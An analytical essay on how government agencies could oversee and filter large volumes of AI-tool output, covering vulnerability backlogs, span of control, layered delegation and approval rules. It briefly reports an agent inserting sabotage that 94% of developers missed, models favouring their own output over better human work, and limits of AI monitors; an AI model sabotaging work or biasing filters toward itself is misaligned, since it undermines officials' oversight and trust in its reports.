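The US government's National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), faced the same problem, and it had a public duty to serve everyone. Its analysts used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE, a step NIST calls enrichment. Security teams everywhere use these details to decide what to repair first, so a few analysts save many others from doing the same research.

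NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, which means much of the growth came before AI was good at finding flaws. Early 2026 brought nearly a third more submissions than the same period in 2025. NIST's analysts enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

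At the 2025 pace, analysts could have enriched about 36,000 of the 93,450 CVEs published by 9 November. In April, NIST decided to stop trying to enrich every CVE. It now prioritizes flaws that pose the most widespread risk, including those that attackers are known to be exploiting, and lists the rest without enriching them. It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the submitting organization had already supplied one. It moved a backlog that had been building since early 2024 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

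This is slack in Galbraith's sense, because the agency lowered its standard to match its capacity. It is also a filter, and NIST admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, so anyone can email to ask for a particular flaw to be enriched. Emailing takes little effort and brings in people who know things the analysts don't, but it helps only those who already suspect that a flaw matters.

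NIST describes the new rules as a way to keep the service stable while it develops automated systems. If those systems work, the human limit will have been temporary. Meanwhile, much of the work NIST gave up has probably passed to the database's users, who must each assess the unenriched flaws themselves.

### Floods of requests

AI also increases the number of submissions that agencies receive from people outside government. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for services that were strained by members of the public using AI to write to them. They scanned 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and kept 84 possible cases across 11 jurisdictions. In every case an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change, and in 58 it was an official.

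In most cases people used chatbots to write text and did the rest themselves. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, blame AI-written claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that officials may be wrong to blame AI for the increases, some of which began before ChatGPT existed. But the study also leaves out any surge that nobody publicly blamed on AI. The strain so far looks moderate to them, and smaller than that of some earlier mass-comment campaigns.

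Agencies can filter less than software security teams can. A court can't discard 95% of its claims because a tool rates them as weak, since each claimant has a right to an answer. AI could summarize a 4,000-page letter, but the judge would still be responsible for whatever the summary left out. Schmitz and colleagues worry most about services where a successful request is worth money or obliges officials to act, and where the difficulty of applying used to hold demand down.

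Governments therefore often try to reduce the number of requests they receive. In 14 of the cases, they made requests harder to submit. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a consultation from certain internet addresses. Such measures work quickly. In the queueing example, reducing arrivals from 99 to 80 a day would cut the wait from a day to 24 minutes. But a fee selects requests by what people can afford, which has little to do with how important the requests are. It also removes some of the access that AI had given people who struggle with forms.

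In 21 cases, governments used AI to handle the extra work, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments or spotting forged medical certificates. Schmitz and colleagues think wider use could greatly raise capacity, though laws often forbid fully automated decisions. Redesigning a service around structured forms and verified identities might work better than either approach, but that can take years.

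US procurement offices have a similar problem. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites Anil Chaudhry, a Transportation Department adviser, who said the department once got perhaps ten responses when it asked companies for information or proposals and now gets 500. At an hour each, one person would need about 12 weeks to read them, rather than just over a day. Chaudhry was speaking loosely at a conference, but even a tenth of that increase would overload an office that was already fully busy.

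The Defense Department has told bidders that it may use AI to summarize proposals and check whether they meet its requirements, while officials make the final judgments. If a summary misdescribes a bid, officials may unknowingly reject the best one. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies how it might tell real ability from polished AI text. It could require bidders to demonstrate a working product, which is harder to fake than a proposal and quicker to judge than 100 pages of prose.

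Limits on each sender are easy to impose but may not reduce the total, because they don't limit the number of senders. In October 2026 the research archive arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 that month.

### Outputs that check themselves

Some outputs need almost no human checking. In July 2026 mathematicians learned that an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. According to the conjecture, a system of polynomial formulas can be run backwards if a certain quantity calculated from the formulas never changes. A counterexample is a short list of formulas for which the quantity stays constant but two different inputs give the same output. A computer can confirm both facts almost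 instantly. The mathematician Terence Tao said the example was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Longer proofs are harder to check by reading, but software can check them. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get bigger. Andreas Maier, a computer scientist, reported that OpenAI had published a method with this exponent in October, and that the November paper added a proof that no method can have a smaller one. OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of an argument.

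People still have to confirm that the statement Lean has checked is the one they care about. If the statement and its definitions take 50 lines, that work is the same whether the proof has 1,000 lines or a million. For results like these, a government could produce a thousand times as much with little more human checking per result, because people would check the statement and not the proof.

Some government work is partly like this. A timetable for 5,000 hospital staff is hard to construct, but a simple program can confirm that no one has two shifts at once and that every ward has a nurse. The program can't confirm that these are the right rules, and staff may discover in the first week that the timetable puts all the new nurses on nights together. A software flaw can also be only partly checked this way, because a program that triggers it on demand proves that it exists but doesn't show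 how much it matters.

Results are harder to check in medicine than in mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checks are nearly free and often instant, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Much of public policy is even harder to check. A trial of a new benefit rule may take two years, and people may still disagree about whether the result was good.

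### Can tools choose what officials see?

When no machine can check the answer, an agency needs a tool that picks out the outputs worth an official's time. Recent tests of AI judgment give mixed evidence on how well AI could do this.

The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested models on eight research problems in AI development. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human expert attempt on each problem, using 24 experts in total and at least two per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it typically matched a result in less than half the computing time, though the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. The model cost about a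 thirtieth as much as the experts.

The best models' efficiency on these problems has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also say they chose problems with quick feedback and answers that are easy to verify. The model didn't have to choose which problem was worth solving, and it received a score after each experiment.

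A tool that sorts an official's reports is seldom scored, and if it buries an important report, nobody may find out for years. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested models on tasks from its own staff, which are closer to this kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A filter with that preference could give an official mostly reports written by other tools and screen out a dissenting memo from a field office.

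The models are improving quickly at this too. In October, the best models averaged 65% in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A month later, the newer Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable.

Other tests point to the same weakness in choosing what matters. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents real records from drug and genomics laboratories up to the point of a decision, then asked what to do next. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, but the best agent met only 41% of the criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't seen that it was relevant. The laboratory's choice may not always have been the best one, so the 41% score could understate the agents' judgment.

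Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 77% for another human researcher. The test used only 92 pairs, so Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

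These results are compatible with TasteVal. The models do well once someone has chosen the question and can score the answers, and less well when they must work out what is important. But choosing a research question is harder than deciding whether an official should read a report, and none of these tests measured how many important items a filter would miss.

An agency could measure its filter's catch rate itself. Suppose it secretly adds to the tools' output 100 reports that officials already know are important, and the filter passes 90 of them. The filter's true catch rate for reports of that kind is probably between about 84% and 96%. The test needs the same number of reports whether the tools produce 1,000 outputs a day or a million, so this part of the checking doesn't have to grow with output.

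However, the planted reports can only resemble problems officials have already thought of. A filter might catch nearly all of them and still drop an objection nobody had made before, much as Consult often recorded people with unusual reasons as having given none. Checking random samples of the rejected items can reveal this kind of error if it is common. To catch a single report unlike any other, the agency would have to rely on a second filter built differently from the first, or on a complaint from the person who wrote the report that nobody had read it.

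## How many tools can one official, and one chain of command, direct?

Someone in an agency has to give each tool its tasks, answer questions that come up and judge the results. The span of control is the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one person directs. Management writers have argued for about a century over how large it can be.

### Graicunas's count

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to calculate why managers with many subordinates become overloaded. His paper appears in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, a collection by Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937). Graicunas thought managers counted their dealings with each person separately and forgot the rest. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has two relationships with them individually. He has two more when he speaks to Dick in front of Harry or to Harry in front of Dick. He must also keep in mind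 what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which makes six. For n subordinates, the total is

relationships = n(2^n/2 + n − 1).

Graicunas counted 44 relationships among a manager and four subordinates, 100 with five subordinates, and 222 with six. He concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates, and preferably four, unless their work is routine.

The formula counts possible relationships, whether or not they occur. Most of them involve groups, because the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each new member. A manager of 12 people has 24,708 possible relationships. But if each of the 12 works closely with only two colleagues, the manager has 12 people and 12 working pairs to think about. For 100 AI tools, the formula gives a 32-digit number, which doesn't show how hard the tools would be to direct.

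The limit of four subordinates comes from an assumption Graicunas made, not from the formula. He assumed that a supervisor could watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 involving groups, which are exactly the totals for four subordinates. He also cited the finding that most people can repeat back only about six digits, but supervising people is very different from memorizing numbers.

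His exception for routine work is more useful for thinking about AI. A manager can handle more subordinates when their jobs don't overlap. The general of a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that didn't regularly deal with one another. Likewise, 1,000 copies of a tool, each searching unrelated code, might be easier to direct than six tools that each design part of a benefits reform.

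Herbert Simon attacked the idea of a correct span of control in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946). He pointed out that the advice to keep spans narrow conflicts with the equally common advice to keep few levels between the top and bottom of an organization. Narrow spans require more levels, so each matter passes through more hands. Neither rule helps an agency decide how much of one benefit to trade for the other.

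### Spans in real organizations

Spans of control vary too much for any single number to be right. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) cites Joan Woodward's study of British industrial firms, in which chief executives had a median of six direct subordinates, while shop-floor supervisors in mass-production firms averaged 50 and sometimes had 90.

Meier and Bohte studied 678 Texas school districts. The average district had 13.8 teachers per school administrator, and districts ranged from 3 to 30.5. There were only 2.4 school administrators per central office administrator. These are ratios of staff numbers, so they don't show exactly who reported to whom. They also reflect how districts organized themselves, and some could perhaps have managed with more staff per administrator.

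Luther Gulick, who co-edited the 1937 collection, expected that an official could direct more subordinates where they did similar work, where staff and conditions changed little, and where everybody worked in the same place. Meier and Bohte found that all three factors mattered, but in different ways at different levels. AI tools don't need to be in the same building as the official who directs them. But if an agency replaced its AI models every few months, officials would have little time to learn what each one gets wrong.

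The best span also depends on what an agency is trying to do. *The Many Faces of Span of Control* (Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty, 2005) analysed nearly 600 public bureaucracies and found some evidence that changing the structure to improve performance on one goal can hurt performance on another. For example, a benefits office that gives each supervisor 30 caseworkers might process more claims but make more mistakes on unusual ones.

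Very narrow spans can have drawbacks too. Jacobsen, Hansen and Pedersen (2023), in *Not too narrow, not too broad*, surveyed 393 nursing managers and 1,699 nurses in Danish hospitals. Nurses whose managers had medium-sized spans reported more leadership and higher job satisfaction than those whose managers had narrow or broad spans. The survey did not measure how well patients fared.

Much of this research concerns work that tools don't require, such as motivating staff and settling quarrels. An official might therefore direct many more tools than people. But a tool can finish in an hour what would take a person a week, so its results may need attention much more often.

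### A formula from robot research

Robotics researchers have a more useful way to estimate spans. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, studied the number of robots that one person can operate. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the standard formula, which in terms of tools is

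tools per person = (time a tool runs unattended / time each interaction takes) + 1.

Suppose a tool runs for 60 minutes and then needs five minutes of an official's time. While it runs, the official can spend five minutes on each of 12 others, so one official can direct 13 tools. If better tools run for 600 minutes, the official can direct 121. But the work a superhuman tool produces in ten hours may be long and difficult to judge. If each tool then needs 30 minutes of the official's time, the official can direct only 21.

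These totals assume the official is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The last column of the table applies that limit.

| Unattended run (minutes) | Each interaction (minutes) | Tools per official | Tools if the official is busy at most 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
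| 600 | 5 | 121 | 84 |
| 600 | 30 | 21 | 14 |

If the interaction took 50 minutes, the span would be back at 13 despite the much better tool. The official could still achieve more, because each of the 13 tools would be doing harder and perhaps more valuable work. The formula doesn't measure the value of their work.

It also leaves out the time a tool may spend waiting because the official is busy with another tool or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the interaction time and tested the result in a simulation where each person supervised four military drones. The predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67%, mainly because people didn't notice when a drone needed help. It fell by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and people stepped in only for exceptions.

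Delays do more harm in drone operations than in most office work, because a drone waiting for its operator may miss its target, while a draft housing plan can wait a few hours for review. Agencies that deal with cyberattacks or emergencies are closer to the drone case.

The number of tools an official can direct also depends on how much the official trusts them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run by itself from how long the person in charge thinks it can. The bigger the gap, the further the number of robots the person directs falls below what the robots' abilities would allow. If a tool can safely run for 600 minutes but a nervous official checks it every hour, the official can direct 13 tools instead of 121. A reliable record of the tool's past performance could raise that number without any improvement in the tool.

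An official may also be able to direct many tools at once. A 2025 dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, criticizes the older formulas for assuming that a person deals with one robot at a time. If one five-minute instruction answers the same question for a group of 50 tools, an official who can handle 13 such groups can direct 650 tools. This works only when the same answer is right for every tool in a group.

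### People supervising AI agents in 2026

Software developers provide the best recent measurements. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several AI coding sessions at once. Eight of them usually ran three. The interviewees' reported maximums were generally between three and eight, though one could hand small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions.

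The researchers then built a dashboard that helps developers plan the work, follow each agent and see which one needs attention. They tested it on 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes for each of two small projects. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers finished 63% more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them.

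The test left out much of the checking that an agency would need, because developers didn't have to review or merge the code. Long and colleagues cite estimates that AI agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. By those figures, one person couldn't read everything that even one agent writes at full speed. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. A developer who runs three agents may therefore be supervising them only loosely.

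*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines how a far larger group of people used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in one week of June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at the same time. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. OpenAI's staff know the product unusually well and may have more suitable work, so other organizations might not be able to match them. But the gap suggests that most users ran far fewer agents than people could have run with the tools of the time.

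Those are peaks, and two agents counted as simultaneous if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Total running time better reflects normal use. On one day in June, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

People were also giving agents longer jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of sampled individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, by an AI classifier's estimate. The robot formula predicts that one person can direct more agents when jobs are longer, unless the jobs take proportionally longer to judge.

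The supervisor spends some time answering the agents' questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. When an agent lacks a piece of information, it can search old records, ask the person, or carry on with parts of the job that don't depend on it. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent works. The best question to answer next depends on the others waiting, so ranking each question separately doesn't always give the best order.

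In simulations with three or four tasks, Wang and colleagues' method reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules. The model assumes the person always answers correctly, which makes the person more useful than a real official would be. Even so, the gain is far smaller than the tenfold increase in span that a longer-running tool might bring.

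Organizations can also reduce the number of questions. Wang and colleagues mention that, if staff are scarce, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the rules for when its customer-service agents refer a case to a person. This is slack in Galbraith's sense, since customers get less human help at busy times.

None of these measurements shows how many agents a person can supervise well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define the question as how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the answer to depend on the goal, the field and how serious a mistake would be. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that giving systems more autonomy can let a supervisor oversee more of them but leave less time to intervene.

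*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI agents already act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for them to keep up. It also argues that AI monitors probably would not solve the problem, because they are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch, though perhaps less so if they run on a different model.

### Layers and lost intentions

An agency with more tools than one official can direct needs layers of managers. Suppose it has 10,000 tools and each person can direct either 10 tools or 10 people. It needs 1,000 officials to direct the tools, 100 managers above them, ten above those and one at the top, which makes 1,111 people in four layers. If each person can direct 100, it needs 101 people in two layers.

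Fewer layers also mean fewer chances for an order to go wrong. In a 1967 paper, the economist Oliver Williamson used what he called control loss, the share of a leader's intention that is lost on the way down, to explain why companies don't grow without limit. If each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended, the second layer carries out 81% of what the leader intended and the fourth carries out 66%.

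But a manager with 100 subordinates has a tenth as much time for each one as a manager with ten. If the share of the leader's intention that survives each layer fell from 90% to 81% as a result, two layers would preserve 66% of it, the same as the original four. Flattening an agency therefore improves control only if managers with more subordinates don't lose too much of the leader's intention at each layer.

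Nobody has a good way to measure an intention as a percentage, and the losses don't always add up like this. Managers can ask what an unclear order means, and leaders can directly inspect work at the bottom. In 1978 the economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that whether control loss limits a company's size depends on how supervisors monitor their staff. AI could make that monitoring cheaper.

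Tools could also take over some of the middle layers. An official might give one instruction to a coordinating tool, which would divide the work among 100 others. Software can pass on the exact words of an order, so little would be lost through forgetfulness or self-interest. If 99% of the leader's intention survived each layer, about 96% would survive four layers.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a small misunderstanding can pass from agent to agent along such a chain until it affects all the work, because current AI agents carry out a wide range of instructions without questioning them. They recommend designing agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. This would reduce control loss but also send more questions back to the official.

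### Conclusions that arrive without their evidence

Reports also lose information as they move up the chain of command. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, March and Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on only the conclusion. The recipient can't easily judge whether the conclusion is right and has to decide how much to trust the sender. The person who first interprets the evidence therefore has a lot of influence over what the agency believes.

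Agencies can't avoid this entirely. If each of four layers reduces ten pages to one, 10,000 pages become one page for the head of the agency. Passing on all the evidence would preserve the doubts but leave the head with 10,000 pages to read.

In a 2004 review of the October 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts had sometimes built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty. If a conclusion depends on three independent judgments, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is about 51%. A reader who sees only the last judgment may think the chance is 80%.

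An AI tool could keep track of those probabilities and link each sentence of a summary to the evidence behind it. An official who doubted a claim could then examine the evidence without going back through four layers of staff. But officials could check only a few claims a day this way. If the evidence were a superhuman analysis thousands of steps long, they might be unable to judge it even with the time to read it.

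### The time it takes to combine reports

A large staff can combine reports faster than one person, but only up to a point. In a 1993 paper, the economist Roy Radner modelled this as adding up a list of numbers. A person can add one number to a running total in each step, so one person needs 1,024 steps to add 1,024 numbers. Several people can each add up a share of the list, then combine their subtotals in pairs.

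| People | Steps to combine 1,024 reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 68 |
| 64 | 22 |
| 256 | 12 |
| 512 or more | 11 |

Adding staff beyond 512 people doesn't speed up the work. Nobody can combine two subtotals until both are finished, and this is true at every stage up to the final total.

This minimum grows slowly. Combining about a million reports would take 21 steps, only ten more than combining 1,024. If a person takes half an hour per step, combining 1,024 reports takes at least five and a half hours. If a tool takes a second per step, the same work takes at least 11 seconds. Radner's result therefore matters mostly for the steps that people must still do themselves. If the last three steps each require rival departments to spend a week agreeing on a common position, the report takes at least three weeks, however fast the tools are.

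Real reports are also harder to combine than numbers, because two reports may contradict each other. In Liang's model, the work of combining people's output is one reason the best team gets smaller as its tools get faster.

### Will spans keep widening?

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, offers a model in which AI widens spans at first and then has less and less effect. Each subordinate takes up a share of the manager's time. AI reduces the routine part of that share. A minimum remains for consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can cheaply try out in advance. The span is

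span = 1 / (f + (c − f)/(1 + gK)),

where c is the share of the manager's time that each subordinate takes without AI, f is the minimum, K is the amount of AI, and g is how effectively AI reduces the routine part. Farach, who works at Microsoft, uses a value of 0.3 for c, which gives a span of 3.3 without AI. If f is 0.06 and g is 1, the span is 12.2 when K is 10 and 16.0 when K is 100, and it can never exceed 16.7. If f is zero, the span reaches 337 when K is 100 and keeps growing.

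The levelling off therefore depends entirely on f being greater than zero. The first version of the model, from February 2026, had no such minimum. Farach added it in September and says it is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. The model also describes managers of people, and Farach cautions that applying it to someone who supervises AI agents needs a separate test.

Better tools might lower the minimum. If a tool can accurately simulate three ways of scheduling a repair, an official doesn't need to guess which is best. Farach cites a test by Pan and colleagues in which AI models had to choose between ways of continuing a piece of work. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% when it would emerge after substantial further work. Training raised the models' scores, so the test doesn't show that such decisions will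 always need people.

A minimum above zero would not cap what the whole agency can do, either. The agency could appoint more managers, though this would cost more and might add layers. It would reach a limit if it couldn't find enough good managers, or if the same few people had to make the decisions.

Some evidence suggests that AI flattens companies. Farach reports that Ewens and Giroud studied more than 3,100 listed American companies and found that the companies had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. That fits both versions of Farach's model and Garicano's model of what happens when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. Government agencies may be slower to change. Lane (2006) surveyed police administrators and found that many agencies preferred to give each supervisor fewer officers, which requires more layers, at a time when businesses and some governments were moving the other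 way.

An experiment by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues suggests why reorganizing takes longer than adopting a tool. They gave about half of some 7,000 office workers access to Microsoft's AI assistant, built into their email, document and meeting software. Workers with the assistant spent less time on email and finished documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. People can answer email faster without asking anyone, but they need their colleagues' agreement to cancel a meeting. The experiment lasted six months and used early AI tools, so it can't show what a more capable assistant would do after several years.

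### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to help staff choose targets. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco wrote that about 20 people using the system had roughly matched the efficiency of a targeting operation in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that employed more than 2,000.

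A hundredfold reduction would be far larger than anything in the studies of software developers, but the corps and the earlier staff are only loosely comparable. The corps was working mainly in exercises, while the earlier staff were fighting a war. Computers and sensors also improved in other ways over the two decades between them. The figure of 20 also seems to exclude many people elsewhere who built the software, maintained it or supplied the intelligence.

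The gain in approvals was much smaller. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one operator could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. If that operator was typical, most of the reduction must have come from work done before approval, such as finding information and moving it between systems. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. Maven was therefore not superhuman at that task, and people had good reason to check its results.

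Later experience suggests that the number of targets can rise a great deal. But the tenfold increase at the US command for the Middle East and the Army corps's hoped-for 5,000 targets a day are the military's own figures, and they don't show whether the targets were well chosen.

The number of people the corps would need depends mostly on how carefully they review each target. At 80 approvals an hour, or 45 seconds per target, 5,000 targets a day would take about 63 hours of work, which eight people could do in eight-hour shifts. If each target needed half an hour of legal and intelligence review, the corps would need more than 300 people, and more still if rules on human approval required more than one person to review the same target.

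## Can officials approve less and still be in charge?

The quickest way for an agency to do more with AI tools is to require fewer approvals. It can delegate, letting a tool or a junior official act without approval of each case, and this takes neither better tools nor more staff. But some bad outputs that an official would have stopped will then take effect. Whether delegating is worthwhile depends on how many bad outputs officials would have caught and how much harm those outputs do.

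### What another signature costs

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Sah and Stiglitz asked how an organization should combine the judgments of people who make mistakes. In their model, each reviewer passes on only a yes or a no, and may reject a good proposal or approve a bad one. In a hierarchy, a proposal moves up only if the level below approves it, so it needs everyone's approval. In what they call a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A committee can require any number in between.

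Suppose three officials review a tool's proposals, and each approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If all three must agree, 73% of good proposals pass (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and only 0.8% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, 99.9% of good proposals pass and 49% of bad ones. The table applies these rates to 100 proposals, of which 95 are good. Its last column assumes the officials review each proposal one after another and stop once the result is settled.

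| Approvals required | Good outputs that take effect (of 95) | Bad outputs that take effect (of 5) | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Any one of three | 94.9 | 2.4 | 118 |
| Two of three | 92.3 | 0.5 | 219 |
| All three | 69.3 | 0.04 | 264 |

Requiring all three signatures stops almost every bad output, but it also stops 26 good ones. If a good output is worth £1,000, unanimity beats the one-signature rule only when a bad output costs more than about £10,700. Requiring two of three signatures is better than either rule when a bad output costs between about £1,300 and £48,000. Unanimity is best only above that range, for outputs such as a repair that could halt benefit payments for a day.

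Reviews take time, which is central to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis. If each review costs £100, none of the three approval rules is worth having unless a bad output costs more than about £4,600.

Better tools weaken the case for approvals further. Leaving review time aside, if 95 outputs in 100 are good, requiring unanimous approval beats requiring none once a bad output costs £5,200. If 999 in 1,000 are good, that threshold rises to about £273,000. Sah and Stiglitz argue more generally that when nearly all proposals are good, any scrutiny does more harm than good. A rule that suited an agency's old tools may therefore be far too strict for its new ones, unless the new tools handle work in which mistakes do much more damage.

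The arithmetic holds only if officials make their mistakes independently. If all three read the same AI-written summary, they may all miss the same flaw, so requiring three signatures would stop few more bad outputs than requiring one. Officials must also be able to tell good work from bad. An official who can't follow a superhuman analysis may approve good and bad outputs at the same rate, in which case the review would only add delay.

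### Do people improve on a stronger tool?

Experiments on people working with AI give some idea of how well an approving official would do. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, much as an official does when approving a tool's work.

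On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one of the experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people alone managed 55%. People who saw the AI's answers managed 69%, because they overruled it too often when it was right. When the task was identifying birds in photographs, an AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI's help scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. By that reasoning, officials should be worst at deciding whether to approve an AI's work when the AI is superhuman.

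Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear when the studies from 2022 and 2023 were taken alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI, combining 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

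The newer analysis gives no separate figure for cases where the AI was stronger. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the analysis found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies. Results were better when people and AI each did a different part of the work, although other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

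Approvers may do badly because they follow wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence questions, the kind on which human judgment should be most useful. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. An official who approved outputs at those rates would stop 22 of the 95 good outputs in the table and only two of the five bad ones. This review would be worthwhile only if the harm from a bad output were more than 11 times the benefit of a good one. The comparison is loose because answering a hard question differs from approving a proposal.

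Better tools can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI examined résumés less closely, and chose worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. In another test it describes, radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they saw wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The more experienced radiologists resisted better, but their accuracy fell too.

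People may be more useful if they give their opinion before seeing the tool's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It also did better than showing them advice with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

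That exception matters a lot for superhuman tools. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, everyone's mistakes are independent, and the AI is right 95% of the time. If each person is right 90% of the time, the procedure gets 98% of cases right. If each person is right only 70% of the time, it gets 89% right, and the agency would do better to let the AI decide alone. People have to be right at least 81% of the time for the procedure to improve on the AI.

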